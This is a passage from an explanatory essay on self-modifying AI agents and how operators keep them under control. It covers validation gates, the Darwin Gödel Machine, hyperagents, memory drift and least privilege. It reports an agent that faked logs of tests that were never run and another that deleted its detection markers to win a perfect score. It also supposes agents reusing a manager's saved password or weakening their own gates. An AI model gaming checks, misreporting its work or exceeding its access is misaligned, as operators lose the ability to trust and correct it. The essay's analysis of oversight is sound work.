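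They measure this freedom by capacity, the largest number of examples on which a family of models can produce every possible combination of yes and no answers. Suppose the answer is yes whenever a number is above some cut-off. This family of rules has a capacity of 1, because it can produce either answer for one number, but for two numbers it can never produce yes for the smaller and no for the larger. If the answer depends on whether a polynomial of degree d is positive, the capacity is d + 1. Polynomials of degree nine can therefore match any set of answers on ten points, so a perfect score on ten points is no evidence of a real pattern.

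Wang and colleagues consider the family of all models a learner could reach through its own edits. They prove that the learner keeps a guarantee of being able to learn from enough data, whatever the data look like, if and only if the capacity of this whole family stays below a fixed limit. A learner without the guarantee may still do well, but nobody can promise this in advance from the amount of data alone.

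Checking each new model separately is not enough, because a family containing a single program has a capacity of zero even though the family of all possible programs has unlimited capacity.

The two-gate rule keeps the learner within the boundary by accepting an edit only if it meets two conditions:

1. On a separate validation set, the new version's error is lower than the old version's by at least 2ε + τ.
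2. The new version belongs to a family, fixed in advance, whose capacity is at most K.

Here τ (tau) is the real improvement that the operator demands, and ε (epsilon) is the most by which measured error is likely to differ from true error for any model in the family. It depends on the capacity limit, the number of validation cases n, and the accepted probability δ (delta) that the estimate fails:

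ε ≈ √((K + ln(1/δ)) / n)

The margin includes ε twice because chance may have made the new version look better than it is, and the old one look worse, each by as much as ε. An edit that clears the margin reduces true error by at least τ, unless the estimate has failed.

Suppose K is 10, n is 5,200 and δ is 5%. If the constant that the formula leaves out is 1, ε is √(13/5,200), or 0.05. An operator who wants a real gain of 1 percentage point must require a measured gain of 11 points. If the current version gets 30% of the validation cases wrong, a new version that gets 18% wrong passes, but one that gets 22% wrong fails, because its true error could be 27% while the current version's is 25%.

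These figures depend heavily on the capacity limit, K. With K at 205, ε rises to 0.2 and the required gain rises to 41 points, which is impossible when there are only 30 points of error to remove. More data reduces ε, but slowly. With K back at 10, reducing ε to 0.01 takes 130,000 cases, 25 times as many as before.

The rule also limits the number of edits, because each one must reduce true error by at least τ. If true error starts at 30% and the best model under the cap has an error of 10%, a τ of 1 percentage point allows at most 20 edits.

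The proof assumes that training and validation cases are independent draws from one unchanging source, that the learner picks the best-fitting model in each family, and that nobody adjusts the cap or the margin after seeing the validation results. An office agent soon breaks the first assumption, because its tasks change and its own actions affect what it sees next. Nobody knows how to calculate a useful capacity for a language model with a growing set of tools, and Wang and colleagues leave that as an open problem. They also acknowledge that large neural networks often do much better than worst-case limits predict, so an operator who applied the formula literally would reject many good changes.

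A bigger limitation for operators is that capacity doesn't measure what an agent can reach. The pay-report agent's mail program adds almost nothing to capacity in this sense. If the tests reward delivering reports on time, the program could pass both gates even though it lets the agent send salaries outside the company. The rule guards against false improvements in performance, so an operator needs a separate limit on permissions.

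The rule also depends on the gates staying as they are. Wang and colleagues point out that a learner seeking higher scores may have reason to weaken the gates. They suggest making the gates unchangeable, enforcing them from outside, or applying the same conditions to any change to the gates.

### Safeguards the agent cannot edit

*Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (Xu, 2026) describes a September 2026 experiment that gives an agent almost complete freedom to rewrite its harness but keeps every safeguard outside the parts it can edit.

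The agent starts with a 49-line harness containing a short prompt, a tool for running commands and a simple loop. In each of five rounds, it attempts 60 tasks from five benchmarks, including ones for programming and bank customer service. The agent's model, running on the same harness, then reads the full records of these attempts and rewrites the harness. The model's weights do not change.

A new version must pass a few automatic checks. It may change only the harness, it must contain more than revised notes, and it must complete a run with a stand-in model. It may add at most 500 lines in the first round, and this limit falls to 100 in the fifth. The agent cannot alter these checks, the sandboxes, the limits on its internet access, the program that records its actions, or the scan for cheating in the evaluations.

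Two of the four models, GLM-5.3 and GPT-5.6 Sol, improved their scores on unseen tasks by about 5 percentage points. That put them roughly level with the same models running on Claude Code and Codex, which are harnesses built by engineers. A third model gained less than 2 points, and the fourth, GPT-5.6 Luna, lost 9.

Luna had added code to delete old messages when a conversation grew too long. The code sometimes deleted information the agent needed, including the user's request, so the agent kept inspecting its surroundings until time ran out. Luna reviewed the records and concluded that the agent was wasting effort. Over three rounds, Luna cut the history the harness kept from 480,000 characters to 48,000, which made the problem worse.

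None of the safeguards stopped this, because none compares the new version's score with the old one's. The agent could not tamper with the gate, but the gate checked very little. Xu lists the missing comparison as a drawback and says the design still lacks an affordable way to validate each update.

A simple comparison would probably have been enough in Luna's case. Xu's final evaluation used at most a few hundred different tasks, and the decline was far too large to be chance. The two-gate rule would need more than 20,000 validation cases to accept a 5-point gain, even with a K of 10. But its guarantee covers every model under the cap and still holds when the same validation set is used repeatedly, whereas a simple comparison becomes less trustworthy each time the agent adapts to its results.

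The experiment does not show whether an agent would remove safety rules from its own harness, because the starting harness contained little more than a prompt, a tool and a loop. Xu names this as a risk and recommends that operators keep safeguards outside the harness and review code the agent writes before using it.

### What a reviewer can read at each layer

A review is only meaningful if the reviewer can tell what a change does, which is much easier for some parts of an agent than for others. *Layered Mutability* (Tallam, 2026) rates the layers of an agent by how easily people can observe and reverse changes to them. The ratings are estimates rather than measurements, but the order is plausible.

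Instructions are the easiest layer to review. A reviewer can compare the old and new versions line by line and restore the old one if necessary. The same is true of skills saved as text, and of harness code if it is short enough. After five rounds, one of Sol's harnesses was 430 lines long, which a programmer could read in a sitting. But a readable change can still have unexpected effects. A reviewer would immediately have seen that Luna had reduced the history limit, and might well have approved the change as a sensible saving.

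Memory is harder to review because a reviewer can read every note without knowing how strongly each will influence later decisions. Tallam tested whether restoring an agent's instructions also restores its behaviour. The agent began with instructions to be careful and open about uncertainty, which Tallam replaced with instructions to be brief and decisive. Under the new instructions, users repeatedly told the agent that they valued speed, and it could save what they said. Tallam then restored the original instructions but kept the memories.

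A second model rated the agent's decisiveness on five difficult tasks, such as whether to install an urgent security patch. The original agent averaged 2.0 out of 7, and the agent with the new instructions and memories averaged 7.0. Restoring the original instructions lowered the average only to 5.4, so 68% of the shift remained ((5.4 − 2.0)/(7.0 − 2.0)).

Tallam calls the experiment preliminary, and its design makes the result hard to interpret. One user message asked the agent to remember that speed mattered more than completeness, so an agent that stayed brisk may just have been following that saved request. Tallam did not test an agent that received the same messages under the careful instructions, which would have separated the effect of the messages from that of the altered instructions. Even so, an operator who restores an instruction file without checking the memory may not get the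 old behaviour back.

A model's weights are almost unreadable. Retraining can alter billions of numbers, and a reviewer could not tell from a list of the differences what the model will now do. The operator can save a copy of the old weights and test the new ones, but the decision to approve a change to the weights has to rest on those tests.

Tallam also warns that many reasonable changes can add up to behaviour that nobody authorised. A gate that compares each version only with the one before it can miss this. If the gate allows each update to make an agent slightly less cautious, twenty updates can make it reckless without any of them failing the review. The operator can guard against this by also comparing each new version with the one that a person originally approved.

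### Tests cover only what someone thought to test

The most obvious objection to this approach is that a change can pass every test and still do harm that nobody tested for. In Xu's experiment, for example, Sol went through two more rounds on a new benchmark after the first five, and its score on image tasks rose by 10 points. Xu knew that new edits can damage old abilities, so each of these two rounds also included 20 tasks that Sol had already solved.

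Sol's score on one of the original benchmarks, GAIA2, still fell from 47 to 38. In the last round, the agent added a rule that made one category of GAIA2 tasks impossible, and the 20 old tasks happened to include none from that category. The agent used those tasks as information rather than as a gate, but a gate using the same 20 tasks would have missed the fault too.

Defenders of review can reply that the tests used to approve a frozen agent were incomplete too. But freezing an agent means taking that risk only once, rather than with every update. The objection is therefore stronger against an agent that changes every day than against one that changes twice a year.

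A better reply is that operators can reduce how much depends on the tests. A plan that allows only new report formats can break fewer things than one that allows any new code. Operators also don't need to test for harms that the agent lacks permission to cause. For example, it can't send harmful email if the mail server refuses its messages.

Monitoring and rollback can deal with some of the remaining risks. An operator who noticed the fall in the GAIA2 score could restore the previous harness and lose little. But a rollback can't retrieve a salary file that has already been sent outside the company. An operator can therefore reasonably let an agent keep changes that pass automatic tests if the effects of those changes are easy to reverse, and ask for a person's approval when a change would give the agent a new key, a new recipient for its data or a new way to act outside the company.

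## The case for letting agents surprise their operators

A change plan can list only improvements that somebody has already imagined, and operators who welcome surprises expect it to miss many of the best ones. If an operator could foresee every step of a task, a programmer could script it, and the script would be cheaper to run than an agent and easier to predict. People use agents for the cases that the script's author did not foresee. Discovery is the extreme example, because it means finding something people did not expect.

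This is a good argument against demanding that an agent never surprise anyone, but it does not yet justify self-modification. An operator can foresee the kind of result an agent will produce without foreseeing the specific result. Someone using a chess program knows its next move will be legal but may still be surprised by it, even though the program hasn't changed. Supporters of self-modification have to show that agents achieve more when they can also change how they work.

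In *Truly Self-Improving Agents Require Intrinsic Metacognitive Learning*, Liu and van der Schaar (2025) point out that most self-improving agents follow a fixed loop that people designed. They argue that such loops transfer poorly to new kinds of task and fail to keep up as the agent becomes more capable, so an agent should be able to judge and adapt its own way of learning. This is a position paper, so evidence for its claims has to come from experiments.

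### New, but not noise

Researchers call a system open-ended if it keeps producing things that are new and interesting. Random noise is always new in a sense, so a useful definition has to exclude it. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) does this by adding an observer who watches the system and tries to predict its next output.

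Artefacts are the system's products, such as aircraft designs, research papers or successive versions of an agent. The observer has seen the first t artefacts and predicts a later one, number T. The loss ℓ(t, T) measures how wrong the prediction is, and E stands for the average over chance.

The system is novel if, for every t and every T > t, there is a still later artefact T′ for which

E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]

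In words, however much the observer has seen, something harder to predict always lies further ahead. The system is learnable if, for every T and all t < t′ < T,

E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]

A system is open-ended for an observer if it is both novel and learnable. Learnable means that seeing more of the history always makes a given artefact easier to predict.

Suppose an observer who has seen t artefacts predicts artefact T with a loss of T − t. After 10 artefacts, the loss is 2 for the twelfth and 10 for the twentieth, and it keeps growing for later ones, so the system is novel. After 15 artefacts, the loss for the twentieth has fallen to 5, so the system is also learnable.

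Hughes and colleagues use two imaginary televisions to show what happens when either novelty or learnability is missing. The first shows only random noise. The observer gradually learns that every pattern of dots is equally likely, and after that no future picture is harder to predict than any other, so the noise is learnable but not novel. The second television switches from time to time to an arbitrary new channel. Its output is novel because each switch may bring something new, but it isn't learnable, because seeing more of the old channels doesn't help the observer predict the next one.

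AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, meets both conditions when the observer is an expert player. During training it kept finding strategies that professionals would rarely have played, and people who studied its games got better at playing against it. An average player would eventually stop learning from its successor, AlphaZero, because AlphaZero's style becomes too unusual to follow.

The definition therefore requires more than surprise, because an agent stops being open-ended for an operator who can no longer follow its changes. Hughes and colleagues warn that such an agent may also be unsafe, since people cannot give informed guidance about things they do not understand. They describe open-ended systems as "increasingly unpredictable by design" and treat steering them as an unsolved problem.

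The definition includes no test for harm or permission. An agent that found increasingly strange ways into other people's accounts could meet both conditions, as long as studying its past methods made an observer better at predicting the next one. The observer also chooses how to measure loss, and therefore which features of an artefact matter. An operator who reads an agent's reports but never looks at how it produced them will be surprised only by what is in the reports.

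### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine may rewrite itself only after proving that the rewrite will help, and in practice nobody can prove this about a real AI system. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a test. Their system begins with one coding agent, built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which can run commands and edit files. Each round has five steps:

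1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. It favours agents with high scores and few offspring, but every agent keeps some chance.
2. A procedure that the researchers wrote examines the parent's logs from earlier tests and proposes one new feature.
3. The parent writes the feature into its own code, which creates a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts ten coding tasks, and more if it does well.
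5. If the new agent still runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent.

The model's weights stayed the same throughout. After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a test based on real problems in open-source software, compared with 20% for the original agent. In a separate run on Polyglot, a benchmark covering several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

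The original editing tool could only replace whole files. Later agents could view selected lines and replace a single piece of text, and they learned to make several attempts at a task and have a model choose the best. A programmer would recognise these as sensible ideas, but it was surprising that the system found and combined them without a person.

The SWE-bench score probably overstates the winning agent's ability, because the system selected it using some of the same tasks. The transfer tests are better evidence. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, which was not used to select it, while the original agent scored 14.2%. The changes also helped when the agents ran on a different model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, where the evolved agent solved 59.5% of SWE-bench tasks and the original solved 19.0%.

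The experiment also shows how a strict gate can block progress. Two of the best agent's ancestors, from rounds 4 and 56, scored worse than their parents. A gate that accepts only improvements, such as the two-gate rule, would have rejected both. The result supports tolerance about what an agent tries in testing. An operator can still be strict about deployment, keeping poor versions in an archive for further experiments without giving them real work.

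Some of the surprises were unwelcome. When the record of a task grew very long, the model sometimes wrote out a command and its output as plain text without running anything. In one case it produced a log showing six unit tests, small checks that code works, all passing, though none had been run. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, an account by one of the organisations behind the project, explains that such logs stayed in the agent's context, so the agent later treated its changes as having passed the tests. This behaviour came from the model, not from self-modification, so an agent unable to modify itself but built on the same model could have done it too.

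The researchers then asked the system to evolve a fix for invented tool use. They scored each new agent on three tasks, giving one point for not inventing tool use and another for actually using tools. To detect invented calls, they placed special markers in the record of every real tool call. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a call rather than making one.

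One agent scored 1.67 without cheating. Another reached the maximum of 2 after only two modifications, but it cheated by editing the part of itself that the test relied on. It removed the markers from its code, despite instructions to leave them alone, so the checker had nothing to find. The researchers had hidden the checking functions from the agent, and they saw this kind of cheating more often when they didn't hide them.

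### Rewriting the procedure that makes the changes

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people wrote the procedure that decided what to change. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let the agent rewrite that procedure too. A hyperagent is a single program that combines a task agent, which does the work, with a meta agent, which rewrites both the task agent and itself. This should matter most outside programming, because an agent that gets better at writing poetry, unlike one that gets better at coding, does not also get better at editing its own code.

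The researchers tested hyperagents on two jobs at once. One was to predict whether a conference had accepted a research paper. The other was to write a reward function, the formula that scores a simulated four-legged robot's movements while it learns. They ran each method five times for 100 rounds. The table gives the median scores on tasks the agents had not seen.

| Version | Paper decisions | Robot rewards |
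|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagent | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Hyperagent with a fixed meta agent | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagent without an archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Solution designed by people | 0.630 | 0.348 |

The starting scores of zero exaggerate the gains. The starting agent scored zero on paper decisions because its answers were in the wrong format, so part of the improvement came from learning how to submit an answer. The last two rows offer a fairer comparison. Hyperagents did somewhat better than the solutions people had designed, but their lead over the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine was not statistically significant. On Polyglot, their score rose from 8.4% to 26.7%, about as large a gain as the older system's. Hyperagents thus roughly matched systems that people had tailored to each job, without needing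 that tailoring themselves.

The hyperagents also produced a pleasing surprise in the final test, which asked for rewards that make the robot raise its body as high as possible. The agents had practised on rewards that make it walk forward. The hyperagents' rewards almost always made the robot jump, while the hand-adapted system's rewards often just made it stand up tall.

The researchers tested whether the agents had become better at improving by moving them to a new job, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. They held the meta agent fixed for 50 rounds and measured the best task agent it produced. The original meta agent's median result was 0.0. Meta agents from the earlier runs reached 0.630 when moved with their task agents and 0.620 without them.

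These meta agents had given themselves abilities nobody had specified. One wrote a program to track scores across generations. Another kept notes on what had worked, and recorded that a recent correction had gone too far, so that its successor was accepting 94% of papers. Under a strict freeze, both changes would have needed approval.

Earlier experience mainly gave the meta agents a head start. After 200 rounds of changes, those with earlier experience reached 0.640 and those without it reached 0.610, a difference that could be chance.

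Zhang and colleagues do not claim to have shown unlimited or accelerating improvement, although *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes hyperagents as "fully open-ended". People still chose the tasks, the underlying model and the scoring, and in the main experiments they also fixed the rule for picking parents. Task scores also do not show that a system is open-ended in the sense of Hughes and colleagues, because they do not measure how well an observer can predict what comes next.

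Ren and colleagues describe two other approaches. The Huxley-Gödel Machine uses the performance of an agent's descendants to guide its search, and Live-SWE-Agent rewrites its tools while working on a problem. Results closer to everyday use are mixed. Cai and colleagues improved OpenClaw on the tasks that MOSS was meant to repair, but one of the four models in Xu's experiment made itself worse.

More freedom does not always produce more variety. In *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation*, Cheong, Cong and colleagues (2026) let a small language model decide how to retrain itself. The model had to learn a passage and then answer questions about it without seeing it again, so it first turned the passage into training text. Earlier researchers had written instructions for this step, such as to list the passage's implications or rewrite it in several ways.

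Cheong and colleagues let the model write its own instructions after showing it the best and worst earlier ones. The model's accuracy peaked at 45.1%, which was higher than when it was told to list implications but lower than the 50.3% it reached when told to rewrite. Its ideas also quickly became similar, and the record of earlier attempts could speed this up. They conclude that such a system may need explicit pressure towards novelty to keep beating carefully designed human methods.

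### Software from people who do not program

Steinberger hardly planned OpenClaw's ability to rewrite itself, but he values what it lets people do. Users who had never programmed began asking their agents to change OpenClaw and sending him the results. He calls these "prompt requests", a play on "pull request", the programmers' term for a proposed change to shared code. He told the Lex Fridman Podcast that they can be poor, but that every person's first one is "a win for our society".

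He also described meeting the owner of a design agency that had never had custom software. The owner now has about 25 small web services that help run the business, and does not know how they work.

This is an anecdote, but it shows a real drawback of requiring sign-off. The agency owner cannot read the code, so he could not meaningfully approve a change to it. A strict rule would force him to hire a programmer, give up the software or click "accept" without understanding the change. He may reasonably prefer to judge the services by whether they help.

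The same ignorance makes him vulnerable, because he would probably not notice if one of the services sent a client's files to the wrong place. Steinberger sees this danger. When newcomers asked him what a terminal was, he told them they should not be using OpenClaw yet, but they installed it anyway. Even in his project, a stranger's surprising change does not go straight to everyone else. He reviews the changes people send him, with help from a coding agent, and starts by asking what problem the person was trying to solve.

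### What a proof checker can check

Mathematics offers the clearest example of a surprise people can safely welcome. An AI system may find a proof that no mathematician expected and that is too long for anyone to read. If the system writes it in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, people can still find out whether it is right. AI-generated proofs passed this kind of check in late 2026.

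Hughes and colleagues argued in 2024 that language models trained on fixed data were not open-ended, but that a model might recombine ideas without end if something outside it could judge their validity. Lean does that for proofs. Mathematicians state the theorem before the check begins and confirm that the formal version means what they intended. The proof contains everything else that has to be right, and checking it affects nobody. It may use surprising methods, such as an idea from a distant branch of mathematics, because Lean checks those steps like any others.

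But Lean checks only the proof, which would be just as valid if an agent had found it by running up a bill on a stranger's cloud account. An agent that cannot modify itself could submit the same proof, so the example supports welcoming unexpected answers more than allowing self-modification.

Suppose someone asks the pay-report agent why an employee was paid twice. The agent finds a manager's saved password, logs in to the payroll provider as the manager and returns the correct explanation. Anyone can check the explanation against the bank statement. Whether the agent was allowed to use the password depends on what the manager agreed to and what the provider's terms permit. The answer includes neither, and the agent has already logged in by the time anyone asks.

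A correct answer is weak evidence that an agent reached it in an acceptable way. The agent that deleted its markers, for example, had a perfect score. NIST, the US standards agency, points out that an AI system may complete a task through a loophole, a problem researchers have known about for years.

The argument for allowing surprising results therefore applies to surprising methods only if they stay inside something the operator can inspect and discard. It covers an odd lemma in a proof or an experimental tool in a sealed container, but not a borrowed password, because using the password affects other people before anyone has judged the result.

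### Whether sandboxes and logs are enough

Supporters reply that operators can contain an agent's unexpected methods without forbidding them. Steinberger recommends a sandbox, a list of approved actions, a private network, and letting only the owner message the agent. He says that OpenClaw is in many ways no riskier than a coding agent with its permission prompts switched off, which is how every engineer he knows works. That so many engineers accept this risk does not show that it is small. He also acknowledges that nobody has solved prompt injection, in which an outsider uses text to take over an agent.

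The research teams used similar protections. The Darwin Gödel Machine ran in isolated sandboxes with strict time limits. The hyperagents ran in containers without general internet access, and the researchers logged every prompt, tool call and code change. Zhang and colleagues reported no evidence of harmful or malicious behaviour in the agents that the Darwin Gödel Machine produced.

These experiments are good evidence for sandboxes when everything the agent needs fits inside one, as in a coding test. A personal assistant usually needs access to things outside the sandbox, and tighter restrictions leave it fewer surprising ways to do its work. A sandbox without internet access would have stopped the agent from sending Steinberger's voice message to OpenAI, but it would also have prevented the transcription that delighted him. He could have approved OpenAI's service in advance, but only if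 he had foreseen the need for it.

Logs restrict an agent less, and they give an observer the history needed to make the agent's surprises learnable. But the agent must not be able to write or edit them. Anyone who relied on the agent's own account would have believed the six invented tests were real, and the markers failed because they were in code the agent could change. The researchers caught the deletion because the archive recorded every modification and the agents could not alter how it worked.

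Somebody also has to read the logs in time. Zhang and colleagues warn in *Hyperagents* that self-modifying systems could change faster than people can audit them, and that sandboxes and controlled tests may become less reliable as the systems grow more capable. Even if someone reads a log promptly, the agent has already used the manager's password by then.

As another safeguard, Hughes and colleagues suggest that an open-ended system should alert its user to unexpected and possibly important artefacts. Steinberger's assistant could have told him beforehand that it had found a way to transcribe his voice message by sending the recording to OpenAI through his account. He would have waited a little longer for his answer and been just as impressed. An operator who asks for this is requiring approval for unexpected methods that reach other people's systems, but the agent can still surprise the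 operator with its results.

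## The case that a ban on self-modification aims at the wrong thing

Steinberger's assistant sent his voice message to OpenAI without modifying itself, so a ban on self-modification would not have stopped it. Critics of the ban draw opposite conclusions from cases like this. Some think the dangers of AI agents are ordinary ones that engineers can manage with supervised development, better measurement and limited access. Others think a ban is far too weak, because an agent that plans better than its operator would be dangerous even if it never changed.

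### Building new abilities without self-modification

In the 2010s, people who worried about runaway AI often imagined a single agent that rewrites itself until it is far cleverer than any person. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Drexler objected that such agents have no natural role in developing better AI.

People change when they learn, but a software system can stay as it is and build another system that has the new ability. A system also doesn't have to keep learning to be good at its job. Drexler points out that an expert scientist who could no longer form long-term memories might still solve problems brilliantly. AI developers routinely separate learning from performance by training a system and then releasing a version that stays fixed.

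Drexler thinks that whether a system modifies itself depends partly on how people describe it. People say a system modified itself if new code automatically replaces the old and it is convenient to regard that process as part of the system. He thinks it often works better for developers to collect data from many copies of a system, use the data to produce one upgrade, and test that upgrade before distributing it.

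Suppose 200 companies use the pay-report agent, and at 40 of them it fails on the same spreadsheet format. If the agents repair themselves, they write 40 different fixes for 40 operators to review. If the developer collects the failures instead, it can write one fix, test it once and send it to all 200.

This partly supports a ban, because it suggests that operators can forbid self-modification and still get better agents. But it also reveals a gap in the ban, because a separate development system could give the pay-report agent its mail program without the agent modifying anything. MOSS already works somewhat like this, since an outside coding agent writes the new harness code for OpenClaw. That counts as self-modification if the coding agent is part of the system, but the risk is the same either way. On this view, an operator should control the release of new versions, whoever or whatever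 wrote them.

Pooled development suits faults that many users share. It suits a personal assistant less well, because much of what the assistant learns concerns one person, who may not want to send it to a developer. It also offers little to someone like the design-agency owner, who would otherwise have to hire a programmer. Drexler warns that the AI services in his alternative could empower malicious people and help someone build a dangerous agent.

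### Whether new abilities arrive without warning

A ban on self-modification appeals to people partly because they fear that AI systems can acquire abilities suddenly. The Center for AI Policy's *Overview of Emergent and Novel Behavior in AI Systems* (2024) compares this to water, which stays in its container as it warms and then turns to gas. Researchers had found tasks on which small models scored near zero and larger ones did well, with few scores in between.

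In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose the correct answer is L tokens long, where a token is a small piece of text such as a digit or a short word. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and the errors are independent, its chance of getting the whole answer right is

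accuracy ≈ p^L

For a ten-token answer, this gives the following results:

| Chance that each token is right | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.80 | 2 | 11% |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 90% |

As p rises from 0.8 to 0.95, the model improves steadily, from an average of two mistakes per answer to one mistake in every two answers. But its exact-match score, which gives no credit for a partly correct answer, jumps from 11% to 60%. A model with a p of 0.5 would probably score zero on a test of 100 questions, which makes the later rise look even more abrupt.

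Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo checked this on arithmetic problems with the GPT-3 family. When they counted wrong tokens instead of requiring a perfect answer, the same outputs showed smooth improvement with model size. When they used more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance on exact match. They also found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities claimed for BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under just two measures, neither of which gives partial credit. They also made abilities seem to emerge suddenly in image models by counting only reconstructions whose error fell below a chosen cut-off.

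Schaeffer told Stanford's institute for human-centred AI that people could perhaps stop worrying about unpredictable emergent abilities, but the paper leaves open the possibility that some abilities really do appear abruptly.

Later research supports the caution more than the reassurance. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained models of several sizes and tested them repeatedly during training. On eight of twelve tasks, scores rose steadily as the models got better at predicting text. On the other four, which were exams and mathematics problems, the models did no better than chance until their average prediction error, or loss, fell to about 2.2. On the two exams, Du and colleagues also measured the probability that the model gave to the correct answer, and found the same threshold even though this measure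 has no cut-off between right and wrong.

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation that partly contradicts both sides. Zhao and colleagues trained hundreds of small models to add numbers, varying only the random seed, which sets a model's starting values and the order of its training data. Near a certain size, some models learned to add numbers longer than any in their training data, others failed, and few fell in between. The two clusters remained when the researchers used a continuous measure. The probability of success rises gradually with model size, but any single model may still seem to gain the ability suddenly. An operator who has tested one model therefore can't assume another trained the same way has the same abilities.

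Smooth measures have not solved the forecasting problem either. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up on multiple-choice tests, found that a model's score depends on how much probability it gives to the wrong options as well as the right one. On one science exam, the log-probability of the right answer closely tracked computing power for about 90% of questions. A measure that compared the right answer with the wrong options did so for only about 40%.

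Besides, operators often care about the all-or-nothing result. An agent that gets nine characters of a ten-character password right still can't log in. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, makes a similar point and adds that researchers may not identify the smooth measure until they have seen the jump.

The same arithmetic applies to an agent's actions. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) shows that small gains in accuracy per step greatly extend the length of task a model can finish. If one mistake ruins the task, an agent that is right 99% of the time has a 13% chance of completing 200 steps, and one that is right 99.9% of the time has an 82% chance. These figures are only illustrative, because real agents can correct some mistakes, and the paper found that others make further errors more likely. But they show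 how an agent could suddenly complete a long workaround that it had always failed to complete before.

Forecasts of new abilities may improve. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, predicted when small language models would learn to continue a repeated sequence by watching for a simpler internal component that forms first. The median warning was 975 training steps, about 15% of the run. In two new settings, the predicted intervals were right for all ten models in one and nine of ten in the other. But the method works for a named ability with a known precursor, and operators mostly want warning of abilities nobody has thought to name. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that researchers cannot yet tell whether new methods will make jumps in ability more predictable.

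The dispute over these jumps matters less to a ban on self-modification than it first seems, because it is mainly about differences between models, and an agent that saves a skill still runs on the same model. An operator encounters the jumps when a supplier replaces the model, perhaps with the operator's approval. An operator who inspects every saved script but accepts each new model without testing it is giving closer scrutiny to the change that needs it less.

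New abilities can also appear when neither the model nor the agent has changed itself. Models became much better at adding large numbers, for example, once people prompted them to work step by step. Researchers at Google DeepMind warn that outsiders may discover such a technique after a model's release, which would suddenly give users access to abilities that have not passed safety testing.

### Limiting access instead of change

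Operators who can't list an agent's abilities in advance can still limit what those abilities affect. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) compare AI to electricity and the internet and reject the view that it is something like a separate species. According to the Austin ML Journal Club's summary of their essay, also titled *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they hold that people can and should stay in control of AI without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs.

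They favour controls familiar to engineers, including audits, monitoring, fail-safes and circuit breakers that stop a system when something goes wrong. The most relevant is least privilege, the rule that a program should have only the access its task requires.

For the pay-report agent, an operator could apply the rule in four steps:

1. Give the agent its own account, so that it doesn't inherit an employee's access.
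2. Let that account read only the pay records that the reports need.
3. Let it write only to the shared folder.
4. Block every other connection, including the one to the mail server.

Any program the agent wrote would run under the same account, so the operator would have little reason to forbid new scripts as long as these limits held.

Narayanan and Kapoor also use least privilege to argue against relying on a model's judgement. To work out whether a request is legitimate, a model might need extensive access to the user's personal information, which would violate least privilege and give an attacker more to steal.

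The approach works less well when the task requires dangerous access. An assistant that manages someone's email has to read messages from strangers and send replies, so the operator can't remove either permission. An agent can also do harm within its permissions. The customer-service agent learned to offer unwanted refunds from a misleading memory, without gaining any new access. People also often grant more access than they intend.

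The blogger oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, thinks Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. She objects that superintelligent AI would be unlike earlier technologies, which makes governance and alignment research urgent. Whether ordinary controls are enough may therefore depend on how capable the agent is.

### An agent that plans better than its operator

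Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn about advanced AI, makes an argument that applies to both frozen and changing agents. It concerns what he calls Vingean uncertainty, after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. Vinge once tried to write about a being smarter than humans, and his editor told him that neither he nor anyone else could write that story.

The standard example in *Vingean uncertainty* is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. If you could always predict Deep Blue's next move, you could play as well as it did by making that move. Its programmers could not play that well, so they could not have predicted its moves. But they knew it would try to win, so they could predict the result of a game better than the individual moves.

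A thought experiment shows that predicting an agent's next move is different from predicting the outcome. You play chess against Deep Blue, and before each of its moves you write down how likely you think each legal option is. A second player, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random according to your probabilities. Your forecast for the next move is the same for both players, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and have a much better chance against RandomBlue. You would suspect that a strange move by RandomBlue was a blunder, but if Deep Blue made one, you would suspect that it had seen something you missed.

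Deep Blue does not have to change for this argument to hold. A frozen agent that plans better than its operator would also find methods that the operator had not considered. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* adds that people may not recognise such a method even when they see it. Someone in the eleventh century might understand cooling a house with river water, but would not recognise a drawing of an air conditioner as a solution without knowing the physics behind it. If a very capable agent's methods would be as hard for its operator to recognise, freezing the agent offers little protection. People would have to limit the capability of the models they build or deploy.

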